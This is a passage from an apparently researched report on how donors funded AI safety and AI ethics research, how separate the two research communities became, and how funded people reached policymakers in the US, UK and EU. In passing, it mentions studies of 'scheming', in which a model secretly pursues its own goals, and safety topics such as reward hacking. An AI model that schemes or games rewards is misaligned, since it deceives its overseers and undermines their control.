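| By January 2019 | Luminate | 0.5 | FAT* conference | Discrimination and lack of accountability in algorithms |

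Excluding the Leverhulme Centre, the table lists about $59 million for safety and $40 million for ethics. Half of the safety money went to OpenAI, though most of its work was not on safety. Without that grant, the ethics total is larger. Open Philanthropy supplied more than 80 per cent of the safety money, whereas no single donor supplied much more than a quarter of the ethics money.

The table's largest omission is Open Philanthropy's spending on AI policy, including $55 million in 2019 for a new centre on security and emerging technology at Georgetown University. If that spending counts as AI safety, the safety side received far more money than the ethics side. The table also leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI and the individual gifts that had long supported MIRI.

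The figures for AI ethics leave out Microsoft's gifts to Data & Society and AI Now, because the sums are not public. The same is true of many grants from Knight, Open Society and the Sloan Foundation, which paid for a workshop on the ethics of big data and a study of the datasets used to train AI. The figures for both fields leave out government research grants and the salaries of researchers inside companies.

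The sums also cover different lengths of time. OpenAI's $30 million covered three years and the Leverhulme Centre's money covered ten. Carnegie Mellon's $10 million was an endowment, and universities usually spend only a few per cent of an endowment each year. Spending 4 per cent would provide $400,000 a year, less than the Ethics and Governance fund gave to AI Now.

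## How separate did the two research communities become?

By the 2020s, people in AI safety and AI ethics rarely wrote papers together or discussed each other's work, although they had many problems in common. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure this gap by studying co-authorship, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh by studying what each side's papers discuss. Both studies found the communities largely separate, but the size of the gap depends a lot on how the researchers sorted papers and people.

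### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences were on machine learning or language processing, but they also included FAccT and AIES. Roytburg and Miller listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They kept papers that matched at least one term, then had a language model read the titles and abstracts and remove papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers.

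The terms also determined how each paper was classified. The 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms counted as safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics terms counted as ethics, and the 609 that matched both counted as mixed. Each author's label came from the combined scores of their papers, and the author network included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

The main measure was homophily, the share of collaborations that are between members of the same community. Suppose Ann and Bob work on safety, and Carol and Dan work on ethics. If Ann has written with Bob, Bob with Carol, and Carol with Dan, two of the three collaborations are within a community, so homophily is 67 per cent. Only two of the six possible pairs are within a community, so if people chose collaborators without regard to community, homophily would average 33 per cent.

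In the real network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers on the same side (homophily). Of the collaborations involving safety researchers, 73.5 per cent were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent. Of every 100 collaborations, therefore, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the sides. The fair baseline for the 83 same-side collaborations is about 51, the number expected if the same people had kept the same number of collaborations but chosen partners regardless of side.

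### How far the method drives the result

The safety terms cover much more than the work of the AI safety community that Open Philanthropy was funding. They include "explainability", "validation" and "out-of-distribution", which are common in ordinary machine learning. A paper on explaining loan refusals could count as safety if it used the word "explainability" and none of the ethics terms. The study therefore compares ethics research with a broad range of technical work on reliability, and many of the people doing that work may never have thought about superintelligence.

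Roytburg and Miller tested their terms on 225 papers that they had already sorted. The terms identified 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but they added the language model because the false-positive rates were 41 and 56 per cent. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 while the other agreed with 113. Roytburg and Miller used the model only to decide whether a paper belonged in the study, and still used the terms to classify it as safety or ethics.

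A bigger problem is that 51 per cent of authors in the network were mixed, meaning they worked on both safety and ethics. The published percentages fit a calculation with only two groups, so the mixed authors must have been either left out or assigned to the side they leaned towards. If they were left out, the 83 per cent figure describes fewer than half of the authors. If they were assigned to a side, a paper by two mixed authors could count as evidence of separation.

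The labels also build in some homophily, because any two co-authors share at least one paper, which helps determine both their labels. For example, two students whose only publications are two papers they wrote together will always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, and found that it was very unlikely to be due to chance. But shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from sharing a paper, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83 per cent that similarity explains. A better test would label each person using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question.

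The study's other well-known figure, as given in its abstract, is that 5 per cent of papers carry more than 85 per cent of the connections between the sides. The analysis behind it ranks authors rather than papers. It traces the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and 88.1 per cent of these chains pass through the 5 per cent of authors with the most connections. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is 86.4 per cent. In most co-authorship networks a few prolific people connect everyone else, so this result reveals little about the divide between safety and ethics in particular.

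The lengths of the chains are better evidence. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels are random. They connect 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from their own. AI ethics looks more like a loose collection of groups than a closed community, which fits the grantee's complaint that the field was "a morass".

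Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they aren't peer-reviewed and many appear again as conference papers. This matters more for AI safety, which has many preprints and blog posts. A researcher who posts only on the Alignment Forum is missing from the network, and probably has few co-authors in AI ethics. The study also leaves out journals, where many of the lawyers and social scientists in AI ethics publish. It therefore covers the parts of both communities closest to machine learning, where people from the two sides are most likely to meet. Including the missing work would probably widen the gap, although company preprints with long author lists could narrow it.

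### What the papers discuss

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh avoided some of these problems by analyzing the text of papers instead of their authors' connections. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model give each one two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how seriously a paper took up the other field's positions, and the integration score measured how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. The scores divided the papers into four groups.

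| Group | What the paper does | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leaves the other field aside or mentions it in passing | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | Puts both fields' concerns side by side without discussing the other field's positions | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Bridging | Discusses the other field's positions and connects them with its own | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
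| Confrontation | Discusses the other field in order to reject its framing | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not available. Of the rest, 95.4 per cent did not engage with the other side. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other side, for example by arguing that worries about loss of control assume abilities that real systems often lack. Safety papers mentioned ethics more often than ethics papers mentioned safety, but most of those mentions were superficial.

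The model's scores are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including all those the model had first placed in the three smaller groups. Their agreement with the model was fairly low at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found them convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not an independent check. The main result could still hold despite many mistakes. If the model had wrongly put one in 20 of the disengaged papers in that group, the three smaller groups together would still make up less than 10 per cent of the total.

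It is harder to say whether 95 per cent is unusual. Most papers in any specialism don't cover the neighbouring one, and there is little reason to discuss employment law in a paper on a new way to detect odd inputs. A similar count for two other neighbouring fields would provide a baseline. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research, because they found the term's practical meaning unclear. The count may therefore be missing some of the papers most likely to connect the two fields.

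### The problems they share

Even in disengaged papers, which don't discuss the other field, the two communities often work on the same things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks and methods in each field and checked which ones each paper dealt with. In disengaged ethics papers, 17 per cent of these came from the safety list, and in disengaged safety papers, 28 per cent came from the ethics list.

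The shared risks include systems that nobody can interpret, misleading benchmarks, secrecy about training data, weak governance and malicious use. Both fields also study what happens when a system is given data unlike its training data. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's patients. A safety researcher would typically ask how much the model's accuracy drops, while an ethics researcher would ask whether it drops more for some patients than for others. They could use the same data to answer both questions.

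Both fields also use some of the same methods, such as auditing systems, trying to trick them into misbehaving, and working out which parts of an input led to a decision. The most striking overlap is in learning what people value. Safety researchers often train a "reward model" to predict which answers people will prefer, then use it to train another system. Some bridging papers take up this method and consider whose preferences it should learn. Some confrontational papers argue in response that people's values conflict too much to combine into a single target. About 30 per cent of the papers in each of these two groups deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers.

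About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with technical work on robustness, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones do. This could be a missed opportunity, because safeguards can interfere with each other. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups, which a team measuring only toxicity would miss.

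### Why neither study shows the cause

Neither study has data on who funded the research. Roytburg and Miller name separate funding streams, along with separate conferences and departments, among the things that sustain the divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they did not study funding, but they think private money, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main reasons some papers confront the other side. They list the effect of funding as an open question.

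The co-authorship data also begin too late to show whether researchers wrote together more often across the two communities before the early grants. They start in 2020, when both ethics conferences already existed and Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for five years. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, and people who meet at a conference often go on to write together, as Barocas said of FAccT. A new conference may therefore increase homophily whether or not a donor helped to start it.

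To find the effect of funding, someone would have to extend the network to years before 2015, add the funders named in papers' acknowledgments, and check whether grantees' collaborations became more one-sided than those of similar researchers without grants.

### How AI safety reproduces itself

Research on how the safety community recruits and trains people gives a better idea of what keeps it separate. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, summarises a study she began with colleagues at Princeton in 2022. They describe an "epistemic culture", the habits and institutions through which a community decides what it knows and passes that knowledge on.

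The path into AI safety often starts online. A student who has read *Superintelligence* can find people discussing it on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. Career advisers at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit in the effective altruism movement, may then point her to a job in AI alignment. By the time she starts, she has learned which risks her colleagues worry about, what they have read and how they argue. Ahmed notes that a growing number of newcomers have no ties to effective altruism, but that they still have to pass through institutions shaped by people who do.

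Forecasting gives the AI safety community a shared sense of urgency. Organisations pay forecasters to predict when a model will reach a certain score on a test. If a model reaches it sooner than predicted, some people in the field take this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than efforts to make it safe, and so as a reason to spend more on safety research. Prize competitions, some offering up to $1 million in total for papers or code, bring in outsiders. Organisers increasingly hold them at mainstream computer science conferences, which builds links with machine learning but not necessarily with AI ethics.

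The AI safety community also chooses its own members. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains that researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and a job in alignment is not enough. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a new research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew. Both practices favour people already inside the network, even without any hostility to AI ethics.

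Ahmed's account is convincing on how the AI safety community passes on its ideas, but less convincing on how much the money mattered. She and her colleagues identified the research, fellowships and institutions that donors were funding, then described what these had produced. Because this method starts with what donors funded, it will find a community that depends on them. Ahmed had also worked at the AI Now Institute, according to Princeton CITP, so she came to the subject from the AI ethics side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that hardly anyone has studied AI ethics in the same way. Its researchers have their own conference, fellowships and donors, and may pass on their ideas just as effectively.

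### The charge of monoculture

Ahmed asks whether AI safety could become an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other views. She worries that well-documented problems, such as discrimination in hiring, would seem less urgent. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a related criticism in *Science* in July 2023. Lazar describes it in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as an argument against a narrow technical approach, because the risks of an AI system depend on the social system around it. For example, a correct estimate from Sepsis Watch, a tool that predicts sepsis in hospital patients, doesn't help a patient if nobody acts on it.

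Lazar also helped to organise a meeting between the two sides. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes two days in November 2023 when safety researchers met people who work on fairness, accountability and transparency. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, notes in its summary that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know a lot about how AI affects people.

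The safety community is less uniform than "monoculture" suggests. Ahmed's own list of safety research includes privacy and algorithmic bias, though under the vague heading "systemic safety". Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers, has become one of the community's most popular subjects. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called this enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers, Transformer reports. Google DeepMind has also pulled back from some of this work. Still, if Hendrycks is right about the grantmakers, a few funders can move much of the field towards one method.

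A commenter on Ahmed's essay predicted that newcomers would soon outnumber established members and change the community's character. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, did rise about twentyfold in three years. Whether newcomers change the culture depends partly on who selects and teaches them.

### Working outside universities

Many safety researchers had practical reasons to build their own institutions. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Universities also cannot afford to train the largest models, and many researchers believe they need a job at an AI company to study them properly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which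 he compared to three years in other fields. A researcher who expects AI to match human abilities within two years may not want to spend several months on peer review. Forums offer detailed comments much sooner, and anyone can read them.

The drawbacks of separation are harder to see from inside a research community. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so "rediscover" existing methods. Another group of researchers has criticised studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. They compare these studies with research from about 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language, in which scientists who hoped for a positive result read too much into the animals' behaviour. They also point out that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers on scheming. Outside reviewers might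 have caught some of these problems, although peer review in computer science is also unreliable, and some overworked reviewers now have chatbots do their reviews.

Researchers outside universities are not necessarily independent either. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff there combed through research papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Nonprofits avoid that pressure but mostly depend on donors with ties to effective altruism. Transformer itself gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so its criticism of the field is not what one would expect from its funder's interests.

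When Krueger asked safety researchers why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

### Whether one field would be better

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the boundary between AI ethics and AI safety is harmful, because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments treat as experts. They would define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy as well as catastrophe. Funders and officials could then judge each project by how much harm it might prevent.

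Some people think a wider definition of "AI safety" would only cause confusion. Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor for its article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that preventing human extinction is obviously different from making sure an image generator shows enough Muslim women in headscarves. The stakes do differ, but one field can cover harms of very different sizes, as medicine does. A more practical worry is that a shared name would not settle how to divide the money. A donor who ranked projects by expected value, as Karnofsky did, could still give nearly everything to work on catastrophic risk.

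The broad definition would also leave out part of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that some of the field's central questions are not mainly about preventing harm. These include who may legitimately hold power over others through an AI system, and what justice requires for people a system has already wronged.

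## How did funded people and institutions reach policymakers?

People from both AI safety and AI ethics organisations took government posts in the early 2020s and helped write AI policy. On the safety side, Open Philanthropy paid for much of the route into government, including a think tank, a fellowship programme and research at the RAND Corporation. The ethics side had more donors and no comparable programme, so the effects of its funding are harder to trace. Job announcements and grant records are good evidence that funded people had access to government. There is less evidence of who wrote particular passages of policy, and very little that a funded person changed a rule companies had to obey.

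### From Georgetown to the White House

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites the Nunn–Lugar law on Soviet nuclear weapons as one of the stories that inspired its policy grants. But Open Philanthropy's staff often could not tell whether an AI policy would do good or harm. For example, strict regulation in America and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

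A grant is less attractive when it might do harm, because the possible harm lowers its expected value. Open Philanthropy therefore concentrated on research, expert advice and people who might later hold influential jobs, and supported particular policies only when it was fairly confident they would help.

Open Philanthropy's largest policy grant was $55 million to Georgetown University in January 2019 to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The centre's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies. Its director of strategy, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the centre planned to prepare staff and students for key policy jobs. Open Philanthropy accepted a risk that the centre would lead to the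 early regulation Karnofsky had warned against. Two more grants in 2021 brought the total to $101.9 million.

Matheny joined the White House in March 2021 and held senior posts there until June 2022. He recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government, according to government documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university for it every month.

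Buchanan helped design limits on the export of advanced computer chips to China. The grant, his job at CSET, his move to the White House and his role in the policy are documented. But there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for the limits, or that the White House would not have imposed them if Buchanan had stayed at Georgetown. He had published a book on cybersecurity and international conflict before CSET existed, and security officials had their own reasons to want an advantage over China. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

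### The Horizon fellows

Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch CSET, found it risky to hire technical experts who had never worked in policy. In 2022 he started a fellowship to train such people, which became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy provided nearly $3 million for the first group. Zwetsloot described the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, then look for a congressional office, government department or think tank to host them. Most receive a base salary of $105,000 a year, which Horizon funds for one or two years.

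In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described where Horizon fellows worked. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked in the departments of defence, homeland security and state. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) called this covert influence, though Horizon listed many of the placements on its website.

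Bordelon cited two critics with different concerns. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows and their allies would draw Congress's attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also expected licensing to protect the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its fellows might write laws that affected both companies.

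Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that many of its policy grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Zwetsloot said Horizon pursued no particular policies and did not select people for their beliefs about long-term risk. In its August 2022 description of the programme, however, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said there that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

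The senators' offices played down the fellows' importance. Heinrich's office said senior staff supervised his fellow, and Young's said his fellow was a biosecurity specialist with little involvement in AI. Bordelon did not quote any fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quoted a person close to Horizon as saying that some fellows have since published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. Zwetsloot's examples of fellows' work included checking AI tools for equity and helping to run the government's free Covid tests.

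By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. Two fellows whom Horizon profiled had worked on export controls, and both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped write it. The programme gave its fellows access to policymakers, but nobody has shown that any of them wrote a particular provision.

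### RAND and the executive order

There is better evidence that people Open Philanthropy supported influenced the wording of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Matheny was by then head of RAND. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, and let Matheny decide how to spend both grants.

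That April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, wrote a plan to license advanced AI. He said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff. He also emailed it to several members of the Omidyar Network, which had helped found the Ethics and Governance fund, so the two sides' policy networks were in contact. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks.

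Section 4 of the order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Senator Ted Cruz wrote in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. He also cited a second Politico investigation, which found that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesman said its staff had made only initial recommendations for some provisions.

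Cruz opposed the order and wanted to show that RAND had too much influence. But RAND agrees that it contributed, so the dispute is over how much. It is less clear that the grants were decisive. Alstott was already circulating his licensing plan in the month of the first grant, so he probably held these views before the money arrived. RAND says that no funder can influence its conclusions. Open Philanthropy may have paid for more work by people it agreed with, which would be channelling. Despite his access, Alstott did not get everything he wanted, since Congress never passed a licensing law.

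### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

The British government had even less expertise of its own. In June 2023 its technology department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI systems. That September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new team in the department, announced that Paul Christiano had joined its advisory board and that David Krueger was helping to plan its research. Its partners included RAND, the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and ARC Evals, the part of Christiano's research centre that tested models for dangerous abilities.

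Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist organisations, and that Karnofsky advised Christiano's centre. The department did not answer Byline Times' questions about conflicts of interest. These ties help explain which experts the government appointed. Donors had been paying people to study extreme risks for years, and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians suddenly wanted their advice. But the advisory board also included the head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, two other security officials and a family doctor, and the taskforce recruited two people from the Collective Intelligence Project to work on the social effects of AI.

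The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the UK AI Safety Institute (2024). The United States announced its own institute at Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and Christiano became the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presented such appointments as infiltration, but Christiano had also led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, which would have qualified him for the job regardless of who had funded his earlier research.

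### From AI ethics into government

The clearest move from an ethics institute into government came in November 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, hired Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West from AI Now as senior advisers on AI. The agency's announcement lists their jobs at AI Now, so nobody disputes this link.

The advisers' effect on the commission is harder to tell. Advisers can help an agency decide which cases to bring, but the commission did not publish their part in such decisions. It had already warned in April 2021, before they arrived, that companies using biased algorithms in credit decisions could be breaking an existing law, according to the National Law Review. Kak and Myers West later returned to AI Now and, in 2023, urged officials to use the powers they already had, including competition law.

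Researchers in the White House science office had more direct control over a policy document. Suresh Venkatasubramanian worked there for 15 months from May 2021, and much of his thinking went into the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Sorelle Friedler, his co-author on fairness research in 2014, helped to launch it and signed the release with Alondra Nelson, the office's deputy director for science and society (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022). Friedler had been a fellow at Data & Society. Rashida Richardson, who had directed policy research at AI Now, also joined the office.

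The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) closely reflects the concerns of AI ethics. It says that people should be protected from unsafe systems, discrimination by algorithms and abuse of their data. They should also know when a system is making decisions about them, and be able to reach a human instead where appropriate. The office says it consulted the public for a year before publishing.

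This is strong evidence that people from AI ethics influenced the wording, but weaker evidence that donors did. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian were publishing on discrimination before most of the large ethics grants were made. On his first day in office, President Biden had also ordered the whole government to promote racial equity, so the White House had reason to hire people like them regardless of what foundations had funded.

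### Foundation-backed groups and the EU AI Act

In Brussels, groups from both sides tried to change the AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, already banned some uses of AI and set rules for others, such as hiring and credit. In November 2021 more than 100 civil-society groups, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, called for stronger protection of fundamental rights. They demanded, among other things, that organisations assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before using it. The final law requires public bodies and some private ones to do this.

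Access Now had received a grant from the Ethics and Governance fund, but for work on data protection. The grant may have helped Access Now build expertise, but it is weak evidence that the fund shaped the AI Act.

The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the EU AI Act to cover general-purpose models. The first draft had no specific rules for these models, but the final version does. ChatGPT was released during the negotiations and gave legislators an obvious reason to add such rules, so it is difficult to tell how much the institute's lobbying contributed.

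### What the policy texts contain

The table compares five texts from 2022 to 2024.

| Text | Catastrophic risk | Rights and discrimination | Legal force | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | Nothing specific | Discrimination, privacy, explanation and human review | None | Archived |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Reports on powerful models; biosecurity | Civil rights and workers | Binding on agencies and some companies | Revoked in January 2025 |
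| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Human rights, fairness, bias and privacy | None | Still published |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Mass casualties and severe financial damage | Nothing specific | Would have bound developers | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Duties on makers of the most capable models | Bans on some uses and rules for others | Binding, with fines | In force, with some duties to follow |

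The Blueprint reflects the ethics side of the split, and SB 1047 reflects the safety side. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that a model could be safe under one and unsafe under the other. A model that marks down Black job applicants would violate the Blueprint, but it would not cause the mass casualties that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill. Open Philanthropy, a safety donor, had given the centre itself $5.2 million in 2022. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then signed a milder law on catastrophic risks a year later.

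The other three texts cover both sets of concerns. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which calls for attention to fairness, bias and privacy, then says that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Vice-President Kamala Harris objected to the summit's narrower focus, asking whether explicit deepfakes of a woman, made by an abusive partner, were "not existential for her".

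Policymakers also adopted some of the wording used in AI safety. The declaration warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the preamble to the EU AI Act uses the same phrase. Ten years earlier, "alignment" had been a specialist term at MIRI and FHI. The declaration is not binding, but the act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The phrase in the preamble does not itself create that duty, but it helps officials interpret the duty.

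Advocates of AI ethics have been at least as successful as advocates of AI safety in getting their ideas into official documents. Campos and Schiff report that government documents on AI overwhelmingly include large sections on its ethical implications. Discrimination was already illegal in many of the areas where governments use AI, so officials could apply familiar principles to the technology. People worried about losing control of AI had no existing body of law to extend.

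### Rules that lasted

Most of the American policies were easy to reverse. The executive order cited the Blueprint as a step to build on, which put some of its ideas into a binding document. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI systems that could affect people's rights. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so the requirement that companies send the government reports on their models lasted less than 15 months. His budget office replaced the agency rules that April, but kept requirements for testing and human oversight in "high-impact" uses.

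Both safety institutes survived, but their names no longer include "safety". Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The British institute still tests advanced models, mainly for dangers to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In May 2026 the institute published research on whether people can keep overseeing AI systems, and agreed to work with Microsoft on testing dangerous abilities.

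The EU AI Act is the most durable of the five texts because it is legislation, and companies that break its bans can be fined up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models that August. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest. Much of what the ethics groups had wanted could therefore take effect well after the rules on the most capable models.

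### Attacks on the donors

Opponents of regulation cited AI safety's funding to attack both the safety and ethics agendas. In his 2024 letter, Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic. This was wrong, since its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, although Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Cruz also claimed that the executive order would impose "woke" safety standards and let the government censor speech. He used a safety donor's grants to discredit rules on misinformation and bias, issues that many people in AI ethics accused that donor of neglecting.

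In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. The two countries differ in too many ways for that comparison to show the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which these donors do not emphasise. Open Philanthropy replied that it funded "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum recognised the risks.

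The office that wrote the Blueprint also faced criticism over its funding. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google with large investments in AI, had indirectly paid the salaries of some of the office's staff. The payments do not show that Schmidt influenced the Blueprint. But Venkatasubramanian, who had worked in the office, later compared Open Philanthropy's placements with Schmidt's and called them "the same playbook".

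People on the ethics side criticised safety donors too. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch says that it takes long-term risks seriously, but that longtermism and effective altruism get "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic gave critics their most concrete argument, because he might have profited from rules that held back Anthropic's rivals. Levine replied that such rules would mainly burden the leading companies, including Anthropic. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

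Opponents of regulation also had wealthy backers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that in May 2026 Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played a key role in persuading President Trump not to sign a new executive order on AI, even though many of Trump's supporters wanted regulation.

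## Did the early pattern last as the funders changed?

The two communities mostly kept separate donors even as some early institutions closed, AI safety moved from philosophy towards experiments, and governments and companies began to pay for work that had once depended on a few foundations. By 2026 the largest safety donor was giving far more than it had in 2019, and ten foundations had formed a large new coalition on the ethics side. The OpenAI Foundation, a newer and much richer donor, funds work on some of each community's concerns.

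Four changes between 2019 and 2024 come close to testing whether an agenda can outlast its first donor.

### The end of the Ethics and Governance fund

In September 2019 Joi Ito resigned as director of the MIT Media Lab over its financial ties to the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The lab was one of the two anchor institutions of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, so the fund lost a leading figure about halfway through its run. Its donors stayed, and *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023) dates their support from 2017 to 2022. The end of that support is a better test of what the money had achieved than Ito's resignation is.

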